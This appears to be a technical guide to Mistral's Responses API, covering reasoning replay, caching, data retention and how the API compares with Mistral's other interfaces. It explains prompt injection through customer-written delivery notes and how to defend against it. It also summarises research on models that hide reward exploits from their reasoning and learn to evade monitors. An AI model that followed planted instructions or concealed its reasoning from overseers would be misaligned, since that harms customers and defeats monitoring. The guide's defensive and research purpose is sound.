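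For a shop, 60% is too low to let Large 4 cancel orders or pay refunds unsupervised, but the tasks are harder than most of what a shop's assistant does. They span several applications, contain deliberate traps, and don't let the model check with the customer, which would settle many doubtful cases. A narrow assistant with two functions and a confirmation button should make fewer mistakes. The shop can measure how many fewer by replaying old customer requests against a copy of its database.

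Many of Large 4's other published scores are for cybersecurity or programming. In programming, Mistral reports 48% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, about level with GLM-5.3 while using 47% fewer tokens per task. It also reports 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. These tasks involve many tool calls, so they show that Large 4 can keep a long loop going. Mistral's previous large model, Large 3, had trouble with this. Vals AI (2025), another testing company, found "a variety of difficulties" when Large 3 had to call tools, and was working with Mistral on one of them. But a programmer can discard a bad change before anybody uses it, which a shop can't do with an email it has sent to a customer.

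### Instructions hidden in results

Someone can also deliberately mislead the model through a function's result. Suppose customers can attach a delivery note to an order, and `get_order` returns the note with the rest of the order. Someone could write a note that tells the assistant to do something the shop never intended. The model receives the note as tokens, next to the shop's instructions and the customer's question, and may follow it. This is called prompt injection. Emails, web pages and product reviews carry the same risk, since strangers write them.

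Mistral has dealt with a related problem in its chat product, Le Chat. According to its changelog, it added a defence in September 2024 after the researchers Xiaohan Fu and Earlence Fernandes reported that a disguised prompt could make the assistant leak personal data. Users had to paste the prompt in themselves, and Mistral says nobody was affected. With tools, the application fetches the text, so the user doesn't have to paste anything.

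Misleading text affects models even when it contains no hidden command. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that bad advice lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a test by 46.7%, relative to its original score, in an experiment by Google DeepMind researchers. Warning the model to look out for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. Bad advice on a test differs from a planted instruction in a tool result, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often an agent would obey one. But the partial recovery suggests that telling the model in the shop's instructions to ignore suspicious notes won't be enough.

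A model that refuses malicious requests may still follow a planted instruction, because the instruction can ask for something that would be normal if the customer had asked for it, such as cancelling an order or changing a delivery address. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models, but those requests are obviously harmful.

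The application can't reliably recognise planted text either, but it can limit what that text can do. The shop can leave the delivery note out of what `get_order` returns, since the model doesn't need it to answer a question about shipping. If the model does need to read something a stranger wrote, the application can leave `cancel_order` out of the requests that follow, or require the customer to confirm any cancellation. `find_order` searches only the logged-in customer's orders, so if the model followed a planted instruction to cancel someone else's order, the application would reply that this customer has no such order.

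## What reasoning items hold and why they are sent back

When the shop's application sent the model the status of order 1042, it also sent back the model's reasoning from the first response. A reasoning item contains the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers or calls a function. According to *Reasoning*, a guide in Mistral's documentation, training encourages models to write out these steps because the extra tokens let them explore a problem further and reach a better answer.

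### Readable, summarized and encrypted reasoning

OpenAI's format has separate fields for three versions of the same reasoning. With all of them filled in, the item for order 1042 might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "reasoning",
  "id": "rs_01",
  "content": [
    {"type": "reasoning_text",
     "text": "The customer wants to cancel only if the order hasn't shipped. I need its status first."}],
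  "summary": [
    {"type": "summary_text",
     "text": "Checking the shipping status"}],
  "encrypted_content": "gAAAAABo..."
}
```

Real items usually contain only one or two of these. The `content` field holds the reasoning as readable text, which the client can display, search or store.

The `summary` is a shorter account of the reasoning. It works well as a progress note for a user, but it leaves out details that the model may need later, such as a calculated date or a rejected option.

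The `encrypted_content` field holds the full reasoning in a form that only the provider can read. The client stores the string and returns it with the next request, and the provider's server decrypts it for the model. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from customers. When it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for doing so.

A provider can also sign reasoning by attaching a code that lets it check whether anyone has changed the data since the model produced it. Unlike encryption, a signature doesn't hide the text. According to *Spring AI 2.1 Message Parts* (Spring, 2026), Anthropic signs the reasoning of its Claude models, while Google attaches signatures to its Gemini models' function calls. Some of Claude's reasoning arrives encrypted. TanStack's *ThinkingPart*, a programming library's documentation page, describes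 such a block as having no readable content, only data that goes back to Anthropic unchanged.

Encryption lets a stateless API hide a model's reasoning and still use it. By default, OpenAI stores each response, so its servers already have the reasoning when the next request arrives. If a customer turns storage off, the client has to send the reasoning back instead. OpenAI's `reasoning.encrypted_content` option makes this possible by adding an encrypted version of the reasoning to each reasoning item. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of a specification that other providers can use to build compatible APIs, includes the same option.

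Mistral's Responses API doesn't store conversations, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning only if the client sends that reasoning back. The API therefore has to give the client the reasoning itself, either readable or encrypted, because a summary wouldn't be enough.

### What Mistral returns

Reasoning items in Mistral's Responses API most likely hold readable text. The Chat Completions interface already returns readable reasoning in `thinking` chunks before the answer. Mistral describes these chunks as the model's reasoning trace and doesn't mention a summary, a signature or encryption. Mistral also lists reasoning among the features available through "Chat Completions or the Responses API". It would be odd for the company to show reasoning in one interface and hide it in the other, especially for Large 4, since anyone who downloads the model can read all of its output.

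That is still an inference from another interface, but a developer can check it by printing one reasoning item from the Responses API. If the item contains readable text, the application can log it. If it contains a long string of random-looking characters, the application should store it and return it unchanged.

Readable reasoning may still be unsuitable for customers to see. The model might write "this customer has asked for three refunds, so check the fraud rules", and the shop wouldn't want that to appear in the chat window. The reasoning can also repeat personal data from a function's result, so the shop should restrict access to its reasoning logs as it does to its order records.

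Separate items would make streaming simpler. In a Chat Completions stream, content arrives first as lists containing reasoning, then as one list containing both the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, and then as plain strings. The client has to handle all three forms, and a mistake at the transition can show the customer reasoning or cut off the first words of the answer. In OpenAI's Responses format, the client can tell reasoning from the answer by the event type.

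### Setting the reasoning effort

Developers can control how much a model reasons. In Chat Completions they use a parameter called `reasoning_effort`, whose permitted values depend on the model:

| Model | Accepted values | Reasoning in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | low, medium, high | Always |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 and Small 4 | none, high | Only with "high" |
| GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash | low, high, max | Always for GLM 5.3; not specified for Flash |

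Mistral recommends starting with "high" for Large 4, which is also the default level. "Medium" is meant for everyday tasks and "low" for simple ones. Developers can't turn reasoning off. Mistral warns those who move from the preview's "none" to "low" to expect slower responses and more output tokens.

A request to Large 4 with effort set to "none" now fails with HTTP 400, the standard error for an invalid request. Mistral announced this in a changelog entry dated 28 October, the day of the Responses API preview. Releasebot, a site that copies companies' release notes, first recorded the entry on 17 November (*Mistral Release Notes*, 2026). The entry covers only the effort levels and doesn't mention the new API.

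Because the interface works with all of Mistral's chat models, a developer might test an assistant on Small 4 with the effort level set to "none", then change the model name to Large 4 and find that every request fails. Mistral's software libraries may not catch the mistake, because they list every value that any of the models accepts. It's safer to keep the effort level next to the model's name in the application's settings and change both together.

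Mistral's guide explains where to put the `reasoning_effort` parameter in Chat Completions and in its Conversations API, which takes it inside `completion_args`. The guide doesn't say where it goes in the Responses API. OpenAI's Responses format uses an `effort` field inside a `reasoning` object, so code that sends `reasoning_effort` at the top level may need changing.

Mistral charges for reasoning as output, at $2.10 per million tokens for Large 4. Suppose the model writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning per request at "high" and 300 at "low". For 10,000 conversations like the one about order 1042, with three requests each, the reasoning would cost $94.50 at "high" and $18.90 at "low". A single wrongly cancelled order could cost the shop more than the reasoning in hundreds of conversations, so the saving is worthwhile only if the model makes no more mistakes at "low" on the shop's own cases.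 The delay may matter more than the money, since the customer has to wait while the model reasons before each call.

### Why the reasoning goes back with the result

Because the API is stateless, the model works only from the text in each request. If the reasoning is missing, the model has its earlier function call but not the plan for using the result.

Suppose a customer writes on a Wednesday: "I need order 1077 by Saturday. If it won't get here in time, please cancel it." The shop's instructions state that delivery takes two days. The model reasons that the parcel must leave by Thursday, decides to cancel only if the dispatch date is later than that, and calls `get_order`. The second request then contains the following input, with some fields left out:

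```json
"input": [
  {"role": "user",
   "content": "I need order 1077 by Saturday. If it won't get here in time, please cancel it."},
  {"type": "reasoning", "id": "rs_11", "summary": [],
   "content": [{"type": "reasoning_text",
     "text": "Delivery takes two days, so it has to leave by Thursday. If dispatch is later than that, cancel. Otherwise keep the order."}]},
  {"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_11",
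   "name": "get_order",
   "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"1077\"}"},
  {"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_11",
   "output": "{\"status\": \"packed\", \"dispatch\": \"Thursday\"}"}
]
```

With the reasoning item in place, the model only has to compare the dispatch date with its deadline, and can then tell the customer that the order should arrive on Saturday.

Without the reasoning item, the model still has the customer's message, the shop's instructions and the result, so it can work out the deadline again. It will usually reach the same conclusion but use more tokens. However, it might count the days differently the second time, or cancel an order that would have arrived on time just because the parcel hasn't left the warehouse.

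Discarding reasoning becomes riskier as a task gets longer. After twenty function calls, an agent debugging a program may have ruled out six possible causes, and part of the explanation may appear only in its reasoning. If the application has discarded that reasoning, the agent may test the same causes again or return to one it had rejected.

Mistral tells developers who use Chat Completions to send back the full assistant message, including the reasoning, in every later turn. It says that removing the reasoning saves tokens but "significantly degrades output quality", though it gives no measurements. In its example, the user asks for 17 × 23 and then asks the model to multiply the result by 3. The reasoning would hardly matter there, because the visible answer already contains 391, but it matters more when the visible output is only a function call.

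The advice very probably applies to the Responses API too, since both interfaces use the same models. The only difference for the client is that the Responses API puts the reasoning in its own item, which makes it easier to return and easier to drop by accident.

### Three rules for replaying reasoning

Returning earlier output to a model is called replay. Spring set out three rules for it in an article published the same day as Mistral's preview. The article is about Spring AI, a library that lets Java programs use models from many companies. Version 2.1 changes how the library stores messages, mainly because earlier versions damaged or lost reasoning.

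The rules are to keep the order, replay the data unchanged, and store the parts instead of the text. Each rule addresses a fault in the older library.

Earlier versions of the library kept text, tool calls and media in separate fields, so they had to guess the order when sending a message back. In version 2.1, a message contains an ordered list of parts, like the list of items in a response. If Claude reasons about the weather in Paris, writes "Let me check that for you" and calls a weather function, the library can now send those three parts back unchanged and in the same order.

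Sending items back unchanged matters most for data the client can't read, such as signatures and encrypted reasoning. The old library had no proper place for either. It also often kept only the last fragment of the reasoning when it merged the pieces of a streamed response. A client can avoid this second problem by saving each item once it is complete. The saved data also has to stay unedited. For example, a shop that automatically removes customers' names from its records would invalidate the signature on any reasoning that contained a name.

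The third rule is about storage. One of Spring AI's existing databases for conversations saves only the text and type of each message. An assistant that uses it can appear to work normally during a conversation, then lose its reasoning when the application reloads the conversation. The customer with order 1042, for example, might approve the cancellation the next morning. If the shop had saved only the text of the chat, it would have lost both the reasoning and the function call the customer was approving.

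A simple way to follow all three rules is to save each item's original JSON, including items of unknown types, and rebuild the input from those records. If a conversation becomes too long, the application should remove whole turns from the beginning, so that it never separates a function call from its reasoning or its result.

### What happens when replay goes wrong

Spring reports consequences ranging from an HTTP 400 error to a model that "quietly loses its earlier reasoning and starts over". Its examples are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It mentions only that Mistral calls its pieces of output "chunks" and that Spring AI's Mistral connection supports the new message parts.

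OpenAI can reject a request that omits a reasoning item. In *A subsequent call generates an error about reasoning being omitted from `function_call`*, a developer describes an assistant that worked until the user's next message. The application then sent back a function call without the reasoning item that had preceded it, and OpenAI returned a 400 error that named both items. On OpenAI's forum, another developer fixed this error by adding a reasoning item with the right identifier and an empty summary. That probably worked because OpenAI had stored the reasoning and could look it up by identifier. A stateless API stores no reasoning, so an empty item would give the model nothing to continue from.

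OpenAI also returns an error if a reasoning item is sent back without the item that originally followed it. The developer who reported this in *Responses API error with "type reasoning provided without its required following item"* found that the failing cases had two reasoning items in a row before the function call. A client that expects exactly one reasoning item per call could easily lose one of them.

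Switching models during a conversation can also cause errors. In *400 Error when chaining sessions between 4.1 and o4-mini*, a developer sent one request to GPT-4.1, the next to the reasoning model o4-mini, and a third to GPT-4.1 again. The third failed because GPT-4.1 didn't accept reasoning items. OpenAI was storing the history, so the developer hadn't damaged it. Spring AI partly addresses this problem by labeling signed and encrypted data with the provider it came from, so that only the connection to that provider sends it back.

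Developers could run into something similar on Mistral's API if, for example, they use GLM 5.3 for routine questions and Large 4 for difficult ones. One model may accept the other's reasoning as ordinary text, or the server may reject it. Developers can easily test this with a two-step conversation before relying on it.

Mistral's documentation warns of worse output when reasoning is missing but doesn't mention an error. If the Responses API behaves the same way, a client that drops reasoning will get no warning. The assistant will keep answering, but less well, and developers may blame the model. To catch this, the application can count the reasoning items it receives and check that the next request contains the same number.

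If reasoning is readable but unsigned, the server also can't verify that the model wrote it. If the shop kept the conversation in the customer's browser, the customer could edit the saved reasoning to read "I have already confirmed that this customer is owed €500", and the model might accept that as its own earlier conclusion. The shop should store the history on its own servers, and its code should check every refund regardless of what the reasoning contains.

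### How much replay helps

In its guide to moving from Chat Completions to Responses, OpenAI reports two benefits from internal tests. Performance improved by 3% on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in software projects, with the same prompt and setup. Cache utilization improved by 40% to 80%. Caching lets a provider reuse its work on parts of a request it has already processed. The guide gives GPT-5 as an example of the reasoning models that benefit.

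These figures don't measure Mistral's API, where the gain from switching is likely to be smaller. OpenAI's Chat Completions doesn't return the model's reasoning, so a client has to move to Responses before it can send the reasoning back. Mistral's Chat Completions already returns the reasoning, so an application that follows Mistral's advice already has this benefit. An application that strips the reasoning out can fix that without changing interfaces.

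Even if the gain were the same 3%, few developers would notice it without a careful test. If an assistant completes 60% of its tasks, detecting an improvement to 63% by the usual statistical standards takes roughly 4,000 runs of each version. A developer with a few hundred saved requests could detect only a much larger effect. Replaying the reasoning still makes sense, because Mistral recommends it and the main drawback is some extra input tokens.

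### Whether the reasoning explains the action

A reasoning item may not fully record why the model acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that leaves out something that influenced it. For order 1077, the text about delivery times seems to explain the decision completely, but something else may also have influenced it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one pointing to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favored the answer, and another was information that appeared to come from unauthorized access to a system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

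Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint involved unauthorized access, where an honest account would matter most, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%.

The researchers also trained models in environments where choosing a wrong answer earned a high reward. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments, they mentioned the exploit in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

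These models are old, and the results may not carry over to Large 4. The tests also used hints that a model could follow without reasoning, so it had little need to write about them. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that on harder tasks, a model that has to work through several steps to do something harmful generally needs to write those steps down, where a monitor can find them.

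Incomplete reasoning can still reveal many errors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it had only the actions. But when the researchers penalized a model during training for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. So a monitor's success depends partly on how the provider trained the model, which customers usually can't check.

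Readable reasoning can therefore help the shop find mistakes, but it is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If the assistant cancels order 1024 instead of 1042, the reasoning may show that it confused the two numbers or misread a date. But if a planted instruction in a delivery note led to the cancellation, the reasoning might mention only that the customer wanted to cancel. An investigator should therefore compare the reasoning with the function results the model received, which the shop has in its own logs.

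## Who keeps the conversation, and how this API differs from Mistral's others

The Responses API doesn't store a copy of the conversation that the application can continue from, so after each exchange about order 1042, the only such copy is in the shop's own database. Mistral also offers interfaces that keep the conversation for the developer, run some of the tools or run the whole agent loop. They differ in how much code the developer has to write and how much customer data stays on Mistral's servers.

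### Stateless and stateful APIs

In a stateless API, each reply depends only on the current request, so the server doesn't need to keep anything between requests. In a stateful API, the server stores the conversation between requests, and each reply depends on both the new request and the stored history. The client sends an identifier so the server can find the right conversation.

Suppose the customer now asks about the teapot. The code for each kind of API might look like this:

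```python
question = "Is the teapot in the same parcel?"

# Stateless: the shop has the history and sends all of it
history.append({"role": "user", "content": question})
response = client.responses.create(
    model="mistral-large-4", input=history, tools=tools)
history.extend(response.output)

# Stateful: Mistral has the history, the shop has an identifier
response = client.beta.conversations.append(
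    conversation_id=conversation_id, inputs=question)
conversation_id = response.conversation_id
```

The first half uses OpenAI's method name, which may differ in Mistral's library. The second half uses Mistral's Conversations API, which leaves the shop with less to store. According to Mistral AI's *Agents & Conversations*, the API returns a new conversation ID each time the client adds to a conversation, so the application still has to save the latest one.

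An API key can read and change only the stored conversations that belong to the person who created the key. If different employees created the keys for the shop's website and phone app, a customer couldn't start a conversation on the website and continue it in the app. A stateless API avoids this problem because each request contains the whole history.

With a stateless API, the application also can't recover a conversation from Mistral if the shop's database loses it. And if a customer sends one message from a phone and another from a laptop at the same time, two copies of the application may load the same history, each add a message, and save the result. The second save then overwrites the first. To prevent this, the application needs a lock that lets only one request at a time work on a conversation.

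A client can return to an earlier point in a conversation with either kind of API. With a stateless API, the client removes the later entries from the list and sends the rest. Mistral's specification for the Conversations API has a "restart" operation, which makes a new conversation from a chosen entry in an old one.

### Why stored history still costs money to process

A language model has no memory of a conversation, whichever API it runs behind. Its weights don't change while it answers, and it can use only the text in its input. A stateful API appears to remember earlier messages because the server adds them to the model's input again. In Mistral's specification, adding to a stored conversation means running the model on the conversation's history and the new entries.

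The model therefore processes as much text as it would if the client had sent everything. Storing the history on the server saves only the upload, which is small for text. A conversation of 11,500 tokens is about 46 kilobytes. Images make the upload much larger. A 3-megabyte photo sent in each of twenty requests adds up to 60 megabytes.

Prompt caching does reduce the processing. A model's intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with exactly the same tokens, the server can save the results for that shared beginning, called the prefix, from the first request and reuse them for the second. If a word near the start changes, the server can't reuse the saved results from that word onward.

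A cache differs from a stored conversation because it contains intermediate results that the client can't retrieve. If the server deletes them, the next request still works but takes longer and costs more. An API can therefore use a cache and still be stateless. Requests to a stateful API can also miss the cache, and OpenAI warns its customers that keeping a session can preserve a shared prefix but doesn't guarantee any reuse.

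Mistral AI's *Prompt caching* recommends sending a `prompt_cache_key`, a label that stays the same for requests likely to share a prefix. The key could be a conversation's ID. Mistral advises against putting sensitive data in it, which rules out a customer's email address. The key makes a cache hit more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Mistral caches tokens in blocks of 64, so a prompt shorter than 64 tokens never benefits from caching.

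The usage data returned with a reply includes the number of cached tokens. In Mistral AI's example, 1,008 of the prompt's 1,013 tokens came from the cache, so the customer pays the full input price for only five. Mistral also says the cached count is always a multiple of 64, but 1,008 isn't, so developers are better off using the count they receive than trying to predict it.

### What twenty requests cost

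A long support conversation might need twenty requests. If the first contains 2,000 input tokens for the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's message, and each later request adds 500 tokens of new messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, the last request contains the whole conversation up to that point, or 11,500 tokens.

The application sends far more than that in total, because it sends the first 2,000 tokens twenty times, the next 500 nineteen times, and so on:

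20 × 2,000 + 500 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 40,000 + 95,000 = 135,000 tokens

Only 11,500 of these tokens are new, and the other 123,500 are repeats. In October 2026, Mistral listed GLM 5.3 Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.03 per million cached tokens. Without caching, the input for the whole conversation costs about $0.020. If every repeated token comes from the cache, it costs about $0.0054, of which $0.0017 is for the new tokens and $0.0037 is for the repeats.

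The cached rate for this model is 20% of its normal input price, whereas Mistral's guide gives 10% as the general rate. At 10%, the conversation would cost $0.0036, but the price listed for the model is the better one to budget with. Rounding down to whole 64-token blocks would leave 556 of the repeated tokens uncached, which adds less than a hundredth of a cent.

Without caching, input makes up most of the bill in a conversation like this, even though an output token costs more than three times as much as an input token. If the model writes 300 tokens per request, its output costs $0.003. In a single question and answer, output makes up most of the bill because there is no history to resend.

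These amounts are too small to matter for one customer, but the input for 10,000 such conversations costs $202.50 without caching and $54.30 with it. The difference grows faster in long agent runs. In a single task, an agent that makes 500 requests, with the same start and the same growth, sends 63 million input tokens, which cost $9.51 without caching and $1.93 if all repeated input is cached.

These savings may not apply to the Responses API. In August, before the preview opened, Mistral AI listed chat completions, fill-in-the-middle requests (in which a model fills a gap in code) and agent completions as uses for caching. Caching very probably works with the Responses API too, since it runs the same models and Mistral lists the cached price by model. Until a developer has checked, the uncached figure is the right one for a budget.

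A developer can test prompt caching in a few minutes by sending the same long request several times with the same `prompt_cache_key` and looking for cached tokens in the usage data. If the API doesn't support the key, it will probably reject the request, as Mistral's API does with other unsupported parameters. The developer can then repeat the test without the key, since the server may cache prefixes anyway.

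### Keeping the prefix the same

Some ordinary programming habits prevent caching, such as starting the shop's instructions with the current time. Every request then begins differently, and nothing after the time can come from the cache. Putting the time near the end of the input avoids this, as does letting the model get it from a function when needed.

Shortening a long conversation has a similar effect. If the application removes the oldest turn before every request, the text after the instructions changes position each time, and the server has to process it all again. Letting the conversation grow and then removing many old turns at once is cheaper. GLM 5.3 Flash and Large 4 both accept a million tokens, which leaves room for this, as the support conversation above uses just over 1% of that.

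Caching can also conflict with safety. The shop might leave `cancel_order` out of the tool list until a lookup shows that the order hasn't shipped. Providers usually put tool descriptions near the start of a model's input, so adding a function during a conversation may lose the cached prefix. But reprocessing 5,000 tokens at full price costs only $0.0006 more with GLM 5.3 Flash, which is trivial compared with wrongly cancelling a €64 order.

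### What Mistral may still store

In Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*, a stateless call is one that doesn't need to store the input or output after the request is complete. Mistral may still store them for other reasons. According to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*, a third-party record of Mistral's privacy policy, Mistral keeps API customers' prompts and the models' replies for 30 days to monitor for abuse, and keeps data from the Agents API until the customer closes the account.

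So if the result of `get_order` includes the customer's address, the address may stay in Mistral's records for a month, even though the API can't use those records to continue the conversation. Resending the history can extend that period. If the application resends a message from 1 November on 20 November, the message becomes part of a new request, which Mistral would presumably keep until 20 December. The shop can limit the data Mistral keeps by returning only the fields the model needs, leaving out the address when the customer only wants to know whether a parcel has left.

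Customers can ask Mistral for zero data retention, which means it keeps inputs and outputs only as long as it takes to generate the reply. Mistral's list of covered endpoints includes chat completions, embeddings, document reading, moderation and speech transcription, but not the Responses API.

The zero data retention option also excludes models in public preview, so requests to Large 4 during its October preview wouldn't have qualified, even through Chat Completions. This rule applies to models, not interfaces, so it doesn't settle whether the Responses API qualifies, but it suggests that Mistral adds this protection after a preview. A customer who depends on zero data retention should assume that the Responses API lacks it unless Mistral confirms otherwise in writing.

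Mistral grants Zero Data Retention (ZDR) at its own discretion and asks for detailed, legitimate reasons with each request, according to Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*. Once Mistral approves a request, the option appears in the organization's privacy settings. The setting applies to the whole organization but doesn't protect everything the organization might use, so developers should still compare the endpoints their application uses with Mistral's list.

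Even with zero data retention, Mistral still stores files uploaded through its separate Files API, files used for batch processing, and traces, which are detailed records that an application can send to Mistral Studio for debugging. A shop with zero data retention for its chat completions could accidentally leave every conversation in Studio because a developer had turned on tracing. An administrator can switch tracing off for the whole organization.

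According to Mistral AI's *Privacy*, the company doesn't train its models on data sent through the API, with or without zero data retention.

The shop also needs a deletion policy for its own database. If a customer asks the shop to erase a conversation, the shop can delete its own copy, and any copy Mistral holds for abuse monitoring should expire within 30 days of the last request. With the Conversations API, the shop would also have to delete the conversation stored on Mistral's servers, and Mistral's specification has an endpoint for this.

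### Chat Completions

Like the Responses API, Chat Completions is stateless. With both, the client sends the whole history with each request, runs the functions and decides when to stop. Mistral AI presents the two together as ways to build a conversation, with vision, reasoning, function calling and structured outputs.

The practical difference is the output format. A developer who switches from one API to the other still has to store as much as before, and the number of input tokens should stay about the same.

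For now, Chat Completions has advantages because it is older. Mistral includes it in zero data retention, documents caching for it and accepts audio through it. Mistral AI's *Managed Agents*, a guide to the company's newest agent product, also recommends it for a single model request without an agent loop, and doesn't mention the Responses API as an option.

### The Agents and Conversations API

Mistral released its stateful interface on 27 May 2025. Its changelog calls this the "new Agents API" because an earlier product with the same name had come out in July 2024. The new API has two parts, agents and conversations, which developers can use separately. An agent is a saved combination of a model, instructions, tools and settings. A conversation is a stored history that a developer can start with an agent or directly with a model.

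The history is a list of entries, such as messages and tool executions. In this respect, the API resembles the Responses API more than Chat Completions. The main difference is that Mistral stores the entries, though developers can turn this off for new history with `store=False`.

The API also leaves less for the application to do, because Mistral's servers run the built-in tools within the same request. The application still has to run the developer's own functions, so an agent that uses both kinds of tool runs its loop partly on Mistral's servers and partly in the application.

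Agents can pass tasks to one another, which Mistral calls a handoff. In Mistral's example, a finance agent might delegate to a web search agent or a calculator agent. Mistral's servers carry out handoffs by default. If the developer sets `handoff_execution` to "client", the API instead returns a response to the application so the application can handle the handoff.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented at the launch that the handoff pattern "always sounds impressive on paper" but that he was not yet convinced it was worth using often. For the shop, one agent with two functions is easier to test than separate cancellation and shipping agents that have to pass order 1042 between them.

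### The end of the Agents API

Mistral now writes in its documentation that "the Agents API v1 is about to be deprecated". When a provider deprecates a product, it advises people to stop using it but usually keeps it running until a later retirement date. Mistral's notice has no date for either the deprecation or the retirement, so developers with existing agents don't know how long those agents will keep working.

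Mistral's recent notice periods for models vary widely. OCR 4.0 had one day, while GLM 5.2 had about a month, from 29 September to 31 October. Both times, customers only had to switch to a newer version of the same model. Replacing an API takes much longer because developers have to change code and may need to move stored conversations, so Mistral will probably allow more time. A developer who needs several months would be safer starting before Mistral announces a date.

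The notice mentions only the Agents API, but it appears on the documentation page for both agents and conversations, and Mistral's migration guide also covers both. Developers who store conversations without creating agents will therefore probably have to migrate too.

The guide directs developers to the Agents SDK, and Mistral doesn't present the Responses API as the successor. The Responses API may still be an easier move for an application that uses only its own functions and already keeps a copy of each conversation, because its developer would mainly have to change the request format and start sending the history. An application that relies on Mistral's web search or code tools would lose them, because Mistral lists only functions as tools for the Responses API.

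Other deprecation notices in the documentation are easy to confuse with this one. Mistral AI's *Deprecated Agents Endpoints* is about `/v1/agents/completions`, a separate endpoint that takes an agent's ID and a list of messages. Mistral AI's *Beta Agents* marks one operation for listing agents as deprecated because it doesn't support some features, such as agent sharing, and names a newer replacement. Neither notice gives a retirement date for the whole API.

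### The Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is a software library, documented for Python, that runs the agent loop for the developer. It is part of Managed Agents, a product that is also in public preview. Mistral AI warns that an update can require developers to change their code.

The library records everything in a session, with one entry for each message, tool call and result. A session is therefore stateful, but who stores it depends on where the agent runs:

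- While developing, the programmer can run the agent inside an ordinary Python program. The session is in that program's memory and disappears when the program ends.
- With the command `agents serve`, the loop and the tools run on the customer's own servers, and Mistral stores the session. This suits tools that have to stay inside a company's network.
- With `agents deploy`, Mistral runs the loop as well, so the customer doesn't have to host anything.

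A deployed agent can resume after a crash from the last model call or tool call it finished, and the customer's application can close and come back later for the result. If a tool call was still running when the machine failed, the agent may run it again, even if the payment system had already sent a refund. The shop would still need a key such as "refund for cancelled order 1042" to prevent a second payment.

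Mistral AI illustrates the product with a bank's payment review agent. The bank's monitoring system flags a transfer of €9,800 to a new account and sends an alert, which starts a session. The agent reads the account's history, the customer's identity records, the sanctions lists and news about the recipient without asking for approval. It then asks to open a case and waits until an analyst approves. The monitoring system sends the alert twice, but the agent reviews it only once, because the bank uses one session per alert.

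With the Responses API, the bank's developers would have to write their own code for the loop, the stored record, the pause for approval and the check for a repeated alert. None of these parts is very difficult on its own, but each has to keep working when another fails.

An agent can also have a sandbox, an isolated computer where it runs commands and edits files, though it has none by default. Mistral can host one for each session, or the developer can run one in a container on another machine. Mistral describes nothing comparable for the Responses API, so a developer who wanted an agent to run code would have to provide a safe place to run it and connect that place through a function.

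By default, a deployed session ends after 24 hours, or sooner if it spends 4 hours idle or waiting for a person. A request for approval expires after one hour. With these defaults, the customer who approves the cancellation of order 1042 the next morning would be too late. The developer can raise the session limits, but would also need a longer approval time. An application built on the Responses API has no such deadline, because the shop keeps the conversation in its own database.

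### The four interfaces compared

| Interface | Who stores the history | Who runs the tools | Who runs the loop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API | The application | The application | The application | Public preview |
| Chat Completions | The application | The application | The application | Established |
| Agents and Conversations API | Mistral, unless the developer turns storage off | Mistral for built-in tools, the application for functions | Mistral for built-in tools, the application for functions | Beta, "about to be deprecated" |
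| Agents SDK | The developer's program while testing, Mistral once deployed | The developer's program or servers, or Mistral | The SDK, on the developer's machines or Mistral's | Public preview |

The Responses API and Chat Completions differ only in the last column. With both, the developer controls every step and has to do all the work. Anyone who wants Mistral to store the conversation today has to choose between an interface that is being phased out and one that may still change.

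### A one-off extraction

Suppose the shop wants the invoice number, date and total from each supplier invoice it receives. Each invoice takes one request, which needs no history or functions, and afterwards the shop only saves the three values.

Chat Completions is the best choice here. With a schema for the answer, the shop gets the three values as data it can check. The reply contains a single answer, so separate items would add nothing. Mistral also offers zero data retention for this endpoint, which is useful because an invoice contains bank details.

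If the shop has thousands of old invoices and can wait for the results, it can send them to Mistral as a batch for half the normal price. But zero data retention doesn't apply to batch files, so a shop that needs it would have to send the requests individually at the normal price. Caching would save little in either case, because the requests share only the short instructions at the start.

### A support assistant with its own database

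The assistant for order 1042 needs several requests per conversation, two functions and a pause for the customer's approval. The conversations belong in the database where the shop already keeps its order and customer records, so that employees can find everything about an order in one place and the shop can apply the same access rules to all of it.

A stateless interface fits this well. Storing the conversation with Mistral would give the shop a second copy to protect and delete, and the shop would still need its own record of what happened to the order. The Agents SDK's built-in approvals would save the shop work, but the loop usually ends after three or four requests, so the shop can write the pause for approval itself.

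The choice between the Responses API and Chat Completions depends mainly on when the assistant has to go live. A shop that wants to launch in December should use Chat Completions. Its format is already stable, and the main benefit of the Responses API, the order of text and calls, matters little when most replies contain one short text and one call. A shop that is only starting to plan can build on the Responses API and see whether it leaves preview before the launch. A shop that needs zero data retention should wait to use the Responses API until Mistral lists it as eligible.

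Most support conversations end within days, so the shop can switch later by finishing existing conversations on Chat Completions and starting new ones on the Responses API. It never has to convert stored messages into items, and its functions, database queries and approval button stay the same.

### A job that lasts for hours

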